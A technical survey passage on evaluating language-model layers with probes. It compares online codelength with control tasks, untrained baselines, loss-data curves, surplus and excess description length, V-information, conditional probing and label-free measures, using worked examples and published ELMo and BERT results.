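Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) offer another explanation for the good accuracy of untrained networks in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*. In 17 edge probing datasets, many test items also occur in the training data. By their count, memorising could solve 97% of the part-of-speech items in the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated newspaper text, but only 3% of the items in the relations dataset.

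They then removed the items that a probe could have memorised. Before this, a part-of-speech probe with one hidden layer scored about 97% on BERT and 83% on a randomly initialised copy. On the remaining items, it scored 84% on BERT and 49% on the random copy. They found similar results on most of the other datasets and concluded that accuracy on filtered data may be enough, and that codelength has no inherent advantage. Their random copies also had untrained embeddings, which makes them easier to beat than Voita and Titov's untrained ELMo.

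Their theoretical argument is weaker. It uses the general formula, in which the model part of the codelength depends only on the number of weights and examples and so would be the same for any two sets of features. But the data part would still differ, and probes of this size don't satisfy the formula's assumptions. Ray Choudhury and Kalra also didn't compute any codelengths themselves.

Repeated words also shorten the code, but this effect is easy to measure with the online code. The researcher can save the loss on every label and separately add up the losses on words that the probe had not seen in training. If a layer's advantage disappears on those words, the advantage came from memorising.

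### Checks to run today

To check the measure against random labels, the researcher shuffles the labels once, keeps the same features and probe, and recomputes the codelength of each layer. Shuffling labels is also a standard control for accuracy. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports 48.75% accuracy for a probe with shuffled labels, close to chance. If the examples come from several sources, a full shuffle also removes any link between source and label. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes language models for information about who wrote a text, shuffles labels only within each source. Any saving in codelength that remains after a within-source shuffle must come from recognising the source.

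A control task is worth adding when the labels are on words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents it as the baseline for probes, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses one for part-of-speech tagging. But if every input occurs only once, a control task is the same as using fully random labels.

**An untrained copy.** The copy needs the same architecture, the same inputs and the same preparation of the features. Randomising all the weights tests whether training mattered at all, while keeping the trained embeddings tests what it added above them. One copy may be unusually good or bad, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a statistical test with many. Adapted to codelength, the p-value is

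p = (1 + number of copies whose code is no longer than the trained network's) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of copies. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048. Testing 24 layers separately and dividing the 5% threshold by 24 would require at least 479 copies. A cheaper option is to take the shortest codelength over all layers for each network, which gives one test for the whole network and needs only 20 copies.

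The paper applied its test to the accuracy of probes, using 100 random copies of BERT. For the sentiment of 1,000 film reviews, every trained layer clearly beat guessing, but none was significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better. The other layers still contain part-of-speech information, but so do the random copies, because much of it is already available from the embeddings and survives random layers.

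Probes can score about the same on trained and untrained networks even when training has worked. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes a network that designs molecules. Probes predicted how drug-like a molecule was with a score of 0.586 from the trained network and 0.581 from an untrained copy. Yet only the trained network could generate good molecules, so these labels were a poor test of what it had learned.

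**The input layer.** Every plot of codelength by layer should include the embeddings, to show how much the later layers shorten the code. For labels on whole texts, *Represented but misread* uses as baselines the average embedding of the tokens and classifiers given only short sequences of letters or words. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a linear probe on the embeddings of place names already explained about 45% of the variation in their coordinates. Random layers above the embeddings lowered this to 38%, while the trained layers kept it higher. An untrained network can be a weaker baseline than the input layer, so a trained layer should beat both.

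These checks need repeated runs, as comparisons between layers do. The runs with real labels, shuffled labels and untrained copies of the network should all use the same data orders and seeds. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) averages its codelengths over ten random orders.

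## How much labelled data is needed, and when the ranking of layers changes

The ranking of two layers can reverse as the dataset grows, even if the probe and the training settings stay the same. In the worked example, the code for 1,000 labels took 720 bits with layer B and 780 with layer A. Suppose Alice sends another 9,000 labels, at a held-out loss of 0.40 bits per label for layer A and 0.55 for layer B. The total is then 4,380 bits for layer A and 5,670 for layer B, so layer A's code is now 23% shorter.

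### The loss-data curve

A loss-data curve plots a probe's expected held-out loss against the number of labelled examples in its training set. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, used this curve to compare several ways of scoring a representation. The held-out loss after training on n examples is the height of the curve at n. The online codelength is the area under the curve up to n:

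L = loss(0) + loss(1) + … + loss(n − 1)

Here loss(i) is the expected loss of a probe trained on i examples. Whitney and colleagues write the sum from loss(1) to loss(n), which barely changes the total. If Alice sends the labels in blocks, the curve becomes a step function.

The table follows both layers of the worked example as the labels arrive.

| Labels sent | Layer A, total bits | Layer B, total bits | Layer A, loss on the next labels | Layer B, loss on the next labels |
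|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 320 | 270 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 400 | 480 | 390 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 780 | 720 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 1,400 | 940 | 940 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 4,380 | 5,670 | – | – |

Layer A has the lower held-out loss from 400 labels onwards, but its code stays longer until 1,400. At 400 labels its code is 90 bits longer, and it takes another 1,000 labels to make up the difference. The ranking by codelength generally reverses later than the ranking by held-out loss because codelength sums the losses on all labels so far, including the high early ones.

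After the first 1,000 labels, the codelength of layer A is 380 + 0.40n bits and that of layer B is 170 + 0.55n bits. The two are equal at n = 210/0.15 = 1,400, which is the difference between the fixed terms divided by the difference between the losses per label. Marty and colleagues apply the same reasoning to rival rules that a single network could learn. A network might recognise water birds by the water behind them, which is a simple rule, or by the birds themselves, which is more complicated but more reliable. Their theory predicts that the network changes to the more reliable rule once the dataset is large enough for that rule's lower loss per label to make up for its larger fixed term.

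As labels are added, the loss of a probe on one layer may level off while the probe relies on a simple rule, then fall again when it learns a better one. A flat stretch at the end of a loss-data curve is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with ten times as many labels.

The fixed overhead makes up 9% of layer A's code for 10,000 labels, but 0.1% for a million. For very large datasets, ranking layers by codelength is therefore almost the same as ranking them by final loss.

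### Reversals in theory and in practice

Whitney and colleagues constructed an extreme example of this reversal. Each input is a string of d random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in certain fixed positions are 1. One representation is the correct label with some random errors, and the other is the raw string. A probe can predict equally well from the noisy label at any dataset size. A probe given the raw string cannot predict the label at first, but after about d examples it can work out the positions by solving a set of linear equations, and it then makes no mistakes.

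Suppose the string has 100 bits and the noisy label is wrong 10% of the time. Encoding each true label from the noisy one then takes 0.47 bits. An ideal learner using the raw string needs 1 bit for each example that gives new information about the positions, and at most 100 examples can do so. The raw string therefore gives higher accuracy after about 100 labels and a shorter code after 213. An ordinary neural probe might not reach either point with any realistic amount of data, because gradient descent is poor at finding rules of this kind.

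Reversals in the ranking of layers also occur with trained networks. Whitney and colleagues measured the codelength, in nats, of part-of-speech tags from each layer of ELMo, using the same data and two-layer probe as Voita and Titov.

| Training examples | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |

With 461 examples, layer 0 has the shortest code by 12%, but with 474,838 its code is 76% longer than layer 1's. This is probably because a probe can learn the usual tags of common words from layer 0 with a few hundred labels, but needs more examples to use the context in layers 1 and 2. Held-out loss was already lower for layer 1 than for layer 0 at 461 examples, at 0.74 nats against 0.75.

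Layers 1 and 2 are in the same order at both dataset sizes, but the smaller dataset doesn't rank them reliably. Their codelengths differ by less than 1% at 461 examples, and each point on the curves averages only four random samples.

The same paper compared three representations of MNIST digits: features from a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the raw pixels, and eight numbers per image from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and restore them. With 60 images, the autoencoder had the shortest code, at 94 nats, against 123 for the CIFAR-10 features and 147 for the pixels. With 31,936 images, the CIFAR-10 features had the shortest code, at 2,165 nats, against 4,898 for the autoencoder and 5,002 for the pixels. A probe can learn from the autoencoder's eight numbers with few labelled images, but they leave out details it needs for the last few percent of accuracy.

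### Surplus description length and sample complexity

Whitney and colleagues regard the dependence on n as a defect, because the size of a dataset is often an accident of what somebody happened to label. They propose choosing a target loss ε (epsilon) instead, and measuring how much it takes to train a probe that reaches it. Surplus description length (SDL) is the area between the loss-data curve and the target:

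SDL = Σᵢ max(0, loss(i) − ε)

The sum has no upper limit on i, but examples add nothing to it once the curve stays below the target. A simpler measure, ε sample complexity, is the smallest number of training examples for which the expected loss is at or below ε. It can also use a different target, such as 95% accuracy.

In the worked example, the results for two targets are as follows:

| Target loss | SDL, layer A | SDL, layer B | Sample complexity, layer A | Sample complexity, layer B |
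|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 bits | 240 bits | 150 bits | 400 | 200 |
| 0.5 bits | 280 bits | over 670 bits | 400 | not reached |

Layer B is better for the easier target and layer A for the harder one, so the choice of target ε can reverse a ranking, just as the choice of dataset size n can. Choosing ε has the advantage that a researcher can usually say how good a probe has to be, whereas the size of the dataset may be unrelated to the question.

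The target loss for SDL must be at least the remaining uncertainty H(y|x), or no probe can reach it. SDL isn't always bounded when the target equals this entropy, although Whitney and colleagues describe it as bounded when they first define it this way. If the loss exceeds the entropy by a/n, as in the general formula for codelengths, SDL keeps growing with the logarithm of n. A target slightly above the entropy avoids this problem, but nobody knows the entropy of a real dataset.

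One suggested target for research benchmarks is the held-out loss of a large model trained on the raw inputs with all the available labels. *Representation quality and the complexity of learning* (2020), by Whitney, Song and colleagues, adds a small margin to this loss for estimation error. In an application, the system's requirements determine the target. For example, if an object detector only needs to be right 80% of the time, the best representation is the one that reaches 80% with the fewest labels.

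A probe may still be unable to reach a target based on the raw inputs from a particular layer, because the layer may have lost some of the information or may hold it in a form the probe cannot use. The layer's SDL is then infinite. For a sweep over layers, it is sensible to use two or three targets, including one that most layers can reach.

**When the data runs out.** If the loss is still above the target at the largest training set, the researcher can report only a lower bound. This is useful on small datasets, where codelength always produces a ranking. With 461 examples and a target of 0.1 nats, all three ELMo layers have only lower bounds, so SDL doesn't rank them. With 474,838 examples, the results are:

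| ELMo layer | Held-out loss (nats) | SDL (nats) | Sample complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | over 40,883 | over 474,838 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 2,765 | 237,967 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 7,070 | 474,838 |

The figure for layer 0 doesn't quite match its codelength. The layer's loss was above the target throughout, so the lower bound should be 92,403 − 0.1 × 474,838, or about 44,900 nats. The error doesn't affect the ranking of the layers.

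Layer 1 needs half as many examples as layer 2, although their final losses differ by only 0.01 nats. Part of the difference in examples may come from the spacing of the training sizes, because the table gives the first size tested at which the loss was below the target. Both measures are also sensitive to the choice of target when the loss approaches it slowly. For example, if the loss after training on n examples is 0.08 + 2,000/n, lowering the target from 0.10 to 0.09 raises the number of examples required from 100,000 to 200,000.

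Whitney and colleagues describe a stricter rule in an appendix, under which an SDL value is final only if the estimated loss is at most half the target. This margin guards against a loss that looks low by chance. By this rule, the values for layers 1 and 2 would also be lower bounds, because their estimated losses of 0.08 and 0.09 are above 0.05, half the target. A less demanding check is to estimate the loss at the largest size with several random training sets and treat the target as reached only if the average loss is below it by more than the variation between the estimates.

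### Excess description length

SDL needs a target and enough data to reach it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* avoids both requirements by using the loss that the final model actually achieves. Excess description length (EDL) is

EDL = online codelength − n × held-out loss of the final model

Marty and colleagues use the area between the loss-data curve and its final level as the model part of the description length. Once Bob has all the labels and has trained the final model, encoding n new labels would take n times the held-out loss. Alice used more bits than that to send her n labels, and the difference measures how much the model learned from her labels about new examples.

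Suppose that, for the 10,000 labels in the worked example, the final probes have the same held-out losses as before (0.40 and 0.55 bits) and training losses of 0.35 and 0.53 bits.

| Measure | What it subtracts from the online codelength | Layer A (bits) | Layer B (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | The final probe's loss on the n training labels | 880 | 370 |
| EDL | n times the final probe's held-out loss | 380 | 170 |
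| SDL, target 0.5 | The target loss for each label, until the curve falls below it | 280 | over 670 |

For layer A, regret exceeds EDL by 500 bits, which is n times the gap between held-out and training loss. This excess reflects a closer fit to the training labels than to new ones. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* uses regret rather than EDL because regret requires no held-out data, and predicts the gap from it.

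EDL and regret are both lower for layer B, even though its code for 10,000 labels is longer. A probe that learns very little also has a low EDL, so a low EDL is a good sign only if the final loss is low too. SDL doesn't have this problem, because the score of a layer that never reaches the target loss keeps growing as labels are added.

The EDL paper describes SDL slightly differently from Whitney and colleagues. It subtracts the model class's best achievable loss once for each of the n labels. Under this version, EDL cannot exceed SDL, because the final model's expected loss cannot be lower than the best achievable loss. The paper proves that the difference between SDL and EDL per label shrinks to zero if training approaches the best achievable loss as n grows. The total difference can still increase, since it equals n times the remaining gap in loss.

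Either area is only a rough measure of how many bits the trained probe contains. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use the area above the final loss to estimate the information in a trained network, but they call the argument heuristic. It subtracts one upper bound from another, and the difference need not be an upper bound. They also built an explicit code for a trained network by training the network on data that a second network generates. That code was typically several times shorter than the area-based estimate, although the two measures usually ranked datasets in a similar order.

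### Random labels and negative values

EDL should be close to zero if the labels are random. With two equally likely classes, no probe can average a loss below 1 bit per new label, however many examples it has been trained on. A probe that always gives each class a probability of 50% has an online codelength of n bits for n labels and a held-out loss of 1 bit per label, so its EDL is exactly zero.

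Regret includes the bits used to encode memorised labels, so it can be 10,000 bits or more for 10,000 random labels. Those bits don't count towards EDL, because memorising doesn't lower the held-out loss. EDL can still be slightly above or below zero if the final probe and the earlier ones differ in how overconfident they are.

Control tasks are different, because memorising a word's tag also helps to predict it in new text. The EDL paper analyses a similar case, in which each example shows one of K equally common concepts and a model needs to see a concept only once. If knowing a concept saves Δ bits on each later example, the expected EDL is about

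KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)]

For 1,000 words whose tags take 4 bits each, this gives 19 bits after 100 labels, 1,057 after 1,000 and 3,998 after 10,000. The limit is 4,000 bits, the length of a table with one tag per word. EDL is defined for any dataset size n, but its value depends on n, so two values are comparable only at the same n.

The paper also proves that EDL is never negative on average if the training and held-out examples are drawn independently from the same distribution and no training step raises the expected held-out loss. High learning rates can violate the last assumption, as can training long after the held-out loss has stopped falling. A clearly negative average therefore suggests that the final model has overfitted, or that the held-out data differs from the training data.

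A single measurement of EDL can be negative by chance, because EDL is a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose the loss on one label has a standard deviation of 1 bit. With 10,000 training labels and 1,000 held-out labels, the term subtracted to get EDL has a standard deviation of 316 bits, while layer A's EDL is only 380 bits. With 10,000 held-out labels, that standard deviation falls to 100 bits, about the same as that of the codelength. The held-out set should therefore be at least as large as the training set, but many probing datasets don't have enough labels for this.

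### From fine-tuning to probes

EDL was designed to tell whether fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained language model on a new task, brings out an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to several families of language models and finds that bringing out an existing ability takes far less information than teaching a new one, in some cases a few bits from a single example.

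The definition applies to a probe with small changes. The encoder stays fixed, so EDL measures only what the probe learns. The uniform code replaces the pretrained model's predictions for the first block. If the researcher retrains the probe from random weights at every boundary, there is no continuous series of training steps. The third assumption then applies to the loss-data curve and requires that more examples not raise the expected held-out loss. Whitney and colleagues make the same assumption when they stop the SDL sum at the first point below the target.

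If a layer has both a low EDL and a low final loss, a few labels are enough to find the property. This resembles the case where a model already has an ability. The EDL paper reports that restricted forms of fine-tuning begin to fall behind at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight for existing abilities and above 1 bit for new ones. Those thresholds come from adapting whole language models, and the theory gives no reason to expect the same values for a small classifier on frozen features.

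### What to report

The most useful result is the whole loss-data curve for each layer, along with n. Running the online code already provides the data for this curve, since the loss on each block is a point on it. The running total at each block boundary is the codelength for a smaller dataset. Both the losses and the totals should be averaged over several data orders. Whitney and colleagues used 10 to 20 training sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Their software, Reprieve, trains the roughly 100 small probes for a curve in parallel, which takes about two minutes on one graphics processor. The ELMo measurements took about an hour.

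The report should also give the range of n over which the ranking holds. In the worked example, layer B has the shorter code from 200 to 1,000 labels, the two codes are equal in length at about 1,400, and layer A has the shorter code from there to 10,000, the largest size tested. If the best probe changes with the size of the dataset, as Li and colleagues found, the report should list the probes the code could use alongside this range.

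The loss on the last block shows whether the ranking is about to change. If the layer with the longer code also has the higher loss, more data will probably widen the gap. If that layer has the lower loss, the gap in codelength divided by the difference in loss is roughly the number of additional labels needed to reverse the ranking. On MNIST, the code for the raw pixels was 103 nats longer than the autoencoder's after 31,936 images, but its loss was lower by 0.03 nats per image. At that rate, the two codelengths would have been equal after about 3,400 more images.

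How many labels a comparison needs depends on how far apart the layers are. The gap between two codelengths grows roughly in proportion to n, while the chance variation in the gap grows with √n. If the losses differ by δ bits per label on average, and the difference on a single label has a standard deviation of σ, the gap reaches two standard deviations at

n = (2σ/δ)²

If σ is 0.5 bits, detecting a difference of 0.05 bits per label takes 400 labels, and detecting a difference of 0.01 bits takes 10,000. Variation between seeds adds further uncertainty.

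For choosing a layer for a classifier that will have 500 labels, the held-out loss near n = 500 labels is a better guide than a codelength for 100,000 labels. To support a claim about how a layer represents a property, the ranking of layers should hold over at least a tenfold range of n. Readers cannot check this if a paper reports only one codelength per layer.

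## How codelength compares with other measures of a layer

Several other scores computed from the same features and labels can rank layers differently from codelength. Held-out loss and codelength depend on the number of labels. Whitney and colleagues show that mutual information instead depends on the level that the loss-data curve approaches with unlimited data.

### Linear-probe accuracy

Linear-probe accuracy is the share of held-out examples for which a linear probe gives the true class the highest probability. It estimates how often a linear classifier would be right if trained on this layer with this many labels. Alain and Bengio compare such probes to thermometers, because a researcher can place them anywhere in a network without affecting it.

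Final accuracy doesn't depend on how many labels the probe needed to reach it, but codelength does. Suppose linear probes on two layers are both right 95% of the time after 10,000 labels, but one reached that level after 200 labels and the other after 5,000. If the slower probe needed an extra 0.5 bits per label over the 4,800 labels in between, its code is 2,400 bits longer.

A high accuracy also means little without a baseline. *Pareto Probing* reports the accuracy of a simple dictionary that looks up each word's label in the training data. This dictionary gave the right part of speech for 86% of English words and for 72% to 87% of words in the other four languages.

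### Selectivity

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on a control task. Hewitt and Liang proposed it mainly for choosing a probe, since it indicates how much of the accuracy could come from memorising words. On layer 1 of ELMo, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and a probe with one hidden layer 97.3%, but the linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 points and the other's was 4.5. Hewitt and Liang therefore prefer the linear probe for this task.

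Hewitt and Liang also found that the probe with a hidden layer often tagged singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in the name of a company, as plural. They suspect that the probe combined separate signs of a plural and of a name, and that the layer itself might not represent this combination. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* disagrees, because the more accurate probe makes fewer errors overall. It adds that knowing a language includes memorising words, so a probe shouldn't be penalised for memorising them well.

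Selectivity and codelength rank ELMo's layers differently for part-of-speech tagging. With Voita and Titov's probe, layer 1 has the shortest code, but selectivity is highest on layer 2, at 7.9 points, compared with 5.6 on layer 1 and −2.6 on layer 0. With Hewitt and Liang's linear probe, selectivity is also higher on layer 2 (31.4 points) than on layer 1 (26.0). In both cases, layer 2 has the highest selectivity because its control accuracy is lower, which probably means that words are harder to recognise there.

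In Hewitt and Liang's results, a bilinear probe for grammatical links between words was more selective on layer 1 (6.7 points) than on layer 2 (6.2), although they describe layer 2 as more selective with every probe. The bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words with a single matrix, was also more accurate on layer 1 (89.7%) than on layer 2 (84.5%).

### Mutual information and the data-processing inequality

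Mutual information, H(y) − H(y|x), measures how much information about y is present in a layer's complete output x, however hard it is to extract. The network computes the next layer's output, f(x), from x alone, so by the data-processing inequality, mutual information with y cannot rise with depth.

1. Anyone who knows x can work out f(x), so learning f(x) as well changes nothing: H(y|x, f(x)) = H(y|x).
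2. Forgetting x can only increase the uncertainty about the label: H(y|f(x)) ≥ H(y|x, f(x)).
3. Together, these give H(y|f(x)) ≥ H(y|x), and so I(y; f(x)) ≤ I(y; x).

The two sides are equal if the step from x to f(x) is reversible.

Codelength can fall from one layer to the next even when the later layer adds no information. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme example of a representation that replaces each distinct sentence with its own whole number. These numbers have as much mutual information with any label as BERT's vectors for the same sentences do. But if the numbering is arbitrary, the labels of some sentences don't help a probe predict those of others, so the code is no shorter than one based on class frequencies. A later layer that turned the numbers back into useful vectors would shorten the code.

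A single token's vector can gain information from the other tokens as it passes through the layers, but the full set of token vectors cannot, because it includes every word from the start. For example, "love" is the subject of "love is blind" and the object of "greed can blind love". Its embedding is the same in both sentences, so it contains no information about the word's role. In later layers, the vector can differ between the two sentences.

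*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* takes this argument further. There are countably many sentences but a continuum of possible vectors, so two tokens in different sentences will almost never have the same vector. If all the vectors are distinct, each identifies its sentence, and every layer whose vectors depend on the whole sentence has the same mutual information with the label. ELMo's layers 1 and 2 would then have equal mutual information, although their codelengths differ. The paper concludes that a perfect probe would provide insights about language but not about the representation.

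Real probes give only a lower bound on mutual information, equal to H(y) minus the expected held-out loss. The paper therefore recommends using the most accurate probe available, whatever its size, and reports the best of 50 probes for each combination of language and representation. For parts of speech, the estimate for BERT was lower than the one for fastText in six of eleven languages. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText.

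If BERT's vectors identify the word, they cannot contain less information than fastText's, which depend on the word alone. The probes hadn't learned to extract that information from 37,769 Turkish training words. An estimate of mutual information from a finite dataset is therefore a point on the loss-data curve, and it depends on the amount of data, as codelength does.

### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the perfect predictor with the best one from a chosen family V, such as all linear probes. The V-entropy Hᵥ(y|x) is the lowest expected loss that any probe in the family can reach with the features, and Hᵥ(y) is the lowest without them. V-information is the difference:

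Iᵥ(x → y) = Hᵥ(y) − Hᵥ(y|x)

The probe family must include probes that ignore the features, such as a linear probe whose weights are all zero, leaving only the constants. This guarantees that V-information is never negative. If the family contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

V-information can increase from one layer to the next. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text does. Its V-information is almost zero for ordinary language-processing programs, but decrypting the message makes the information usable.

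**The link to codelength.** In terms of the loss-data curve, the expected online codelength is

L(n) = n Hᵥ(y|x) + Σᵢ [loss(i) − Hᵥ(y|x)]

The first term is the codelength of the labels if Bob had the best probe in the family from the start, and the sum is the extra codelength from having to learn that probe. If training approaches the best probe as data accumulates, the sum divided by n shrinks to zero. The codelength per label then approaches Hᵥ(y|x), and the reduction per label relative to the class-frequency code approaches the V-information.

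For layers A and B of the worked example, suppose that the four classes are equally common and that the held-out losses stay at 0.40 and 0.55 bits. The savings in bits per label are then:

| Number of labels | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| 1,400 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 10,000 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.60 | 1.45 |
| No limit (V-information) | 1.60 | 1.45 |

Layer A has higher V-information, but layer B has a shorter codelength with fewer than 1,400 labels. Hewitt and colleagues call the two measures complementary because V-information doesn't measure how many examples a probe needs.

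The two can also disagree because V-information assumes that somebody finds the best probe in the family. For the string of random bits, the V-information is one bit per label if the family includes large enough probes, but the codelength of an ordinary neural probe may stay close to that of the uniform code.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) defines Bayesian mutual information for finite data as the amount by which the features reduce a learner's expected loss on the next label after it has seen N examples. The paper proves that this reduction approaches V-information as N grows, under certain conditions on the learner's prior. Summing the reductions over every label in a sequence gives how much shorter a Bayesian code for the labels is expected to be when it uses the features.

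Unlike V-information, this quantity can be negative. Suppose a learner starts out believing that two fair coins match two times out of three, when they are independent. Seeing one coin raises its expected loss on the other from 1 bit to 1.085 bits. Similarly, when Pimentel and Cotterell had very few labels, their probes predicted worse with BERT's vectors than with no features, because the probes overfitted.

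Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in estimating V-information from a sample, which is one advantage of V-information over mutual information. However, the bound is too loose for comparing similar layers. It adds a term for the complexity of the probe family to a term for chance. At 90% confidence, if no loss exceeds 10 nats, the chance term alone is 0.49 nats for 10,000 examples and 0.05 nats for the 950,028 part-of-speech labels. The held-out losses of ELMo's layers 1 and 2 differ by only about 0.01 nats.

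### Conditional probing

A layer could represent the part of speech only for words that can have several, such as "walk". It would contain exactly what the embeddings lack, but its code would be long because it omits the tag for words that have only one usual tag, and most words do. Subtracting the embeddings' baseline score from the layer's score would even give a negative result.

Hewitt and colleagues measure what such a layer adds. They train one probe on the baseline features b joined to the layer's features x, and another on b joined to a vector of zeros. The difference between their losses estimates

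Iᵥ(x → y | b) = Hᵥ(y|b) − Hᵥ(y|b, x)

The layer no longer has to repeat what the baseline already provides. With true mutual information, this would make no difference if the layer's vectors identified the word, because they would already contain everything in the baseline. With a limited family of probes, the two calculations can give different answers.

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on ELMo, with layer 0 as the baseline. The table gives V-information in bits.

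| Labels | Layer 1, baseline subtracted | Layer 2, baseline subtracted | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, detailed tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical link | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Names | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, conditioning on layer 0 removes most of layer 1's lead over layer 2 with the detailed tags and half of it with the coarse ones. Much of what layer 2 lacks is therefore information that layer 0 already has. In RoBERTa, a language model with twelve layers above its embeddings, only subtracting the baseline makes part-of-speech information appear to fade in the later layers, while the conditional score stays high much deeper into the network. Conditioning did not change the pattern for names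 and sentiment.

Small differences in this table are unreliable. In theory, the conditional score cannot be lower than the baseline-subtracted score, since a probe given both sets of features can ignore the baseline features. But for sentiment on layer 1 it is 0.01 bits lower, so errors of that size occur. Layer 1's remaining lead on detailed tags is no larger than this error.

Hewitt and colleagues point out that the same method can be used with codelength. Researchers would compute one codelength from the embeddings alone and another from the embeddings joined to the layer, then subtract the second from the first. On ELMo, this would show how much of layer 1's 19-kilobit lead over layer 2 comes from information about the word itself. The joined features are twice as wide, which may slow learning and could make the difference negative on a small dataset.

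### The accuracy–complexity frontier

Codelength is a single number that adds the bits needed to encode the probe to the bits needed to encode the labels, while *Pareto Probing* measures accuracy and complexity separately. The researcher trains many probes on each representation and plots them on these two axes. The frontier consists of the probes that no other probe beats on both, so it shows how accurate a probe of a given complexity can be. The area under the frontier, called the hypervolume, gives a single score, but *Pareto Probing* advises against reporting that score without the curve.

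The paper measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix and by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which is large when the matrix stretches vectors strongly in many directions. It measured the complexity of probes with hidden layers by their accuracy on training data with shuffled labels, which reflects how much a probe can memorise.

In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and one-hot vectors, which encode only a word's identity, gave higher part-of-speech accuracy than BERT at every nuclear norm. The paper attributes this to the task being too easy. When probes had to reconstruct the grammatical structure of whole sentences, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText. BERT also scored higher in the other languages except Marathi, which had by far the smallest dataset.

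One-hot vectors would probably look worse under codelength than under the nuclear norm. The paper trained a vector for each word along with the probe, but the nuclear norm covers only the probe's matrix, so this table of word vectors added nothing to the measured complexity. A codelength includes the bits needed to learn the table.

*Pareto Probing* objects that a description length depends on the prior, which a researcher could choose to favour certain probes. This is a fair criticism of the variational and Bayesian codes, but the online code has no explicit prior, and the paper accepts that this code can compare different kinds of probes. The Pareto frontier avoids fixing how many bits describing the probe are worth one bit describing the labels, but it may not rank two layers, because their frontiers can cross.

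### Measures that need no labels

Labels are expensive, so some researchers score layers from the features alone. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared three kinds of score:

- **Entropy** measures how evenly the vectors spread over different directions.
- **Curvature** is the average angle between one step and the next when moving through a text token by token.
- **Invariance** measures how close a text's vector stays to that of a slightly altered copy, for example one with typing errors.

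To compute the entropy, they put the vectors in the rows of a matrix Z and find the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ. Dividing each eigenvalue by the total gives shares p₁, p₂, …, and the entropy is

S = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

A low value means a few directions dominate, and e^S is roughly the number of directions in use. When the rows are the token vectors of a single text, the result is the prompt entropy.

Skean and colleagues then tested the layers of several language models on 32 tasks, including classification, clustering and reranking. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average improvements of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The comparison somewhat favours intermediate layers because it picks the best of many and compares it with a single last layer. In models that predict the next token, entropy dipped in the middle layers, and they link this compression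 to the good results there.

They found the same pattern in an image model trained to predict the next patch of a picture. In four other image models, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. They conclude that the training objective, rather than the type of data, produces the peak in the middle layers.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, dispute that the layers with the lowest entropy are the best. They studied versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models. Performance on classification, retrieval and text similarity stalled or fell between 40% and 60% of the depth, where entropy was near its minimum. The strongest representations were usually in later layers, after entropy had begun to rise again, but not always in the last layer.

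They also tested whether a sentence's vector was closer to a paraphrase or to a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. In the middle layers, it was most often closer to the sentence with the different meaning. One of the embedding models was also weak in these layers even though its entropy stayed roughly constant with depth, so low entropy alone cannot explain the weakness.

Both studies find that the last layer is often not the best, but they used mostly different models and disagree about whether low entropy indicates a good representation. The correlations in *Layer by Layer* don't resolve this disagreement. Its main measure of association, distance correlation, has no sign, so a high value doesn't show whether more or less entropy is better. Any two quantities that change smoothly with depth also tend to be associated across layers.

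Entropy also depends on the scale of the features. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated features with mean zero and equal variance, so e^S is 100. Multiplying one feature by 100 lowers e^S to 1.1. This rescaling doesn't change the codelength if the researcher standardises the features before training the probe.

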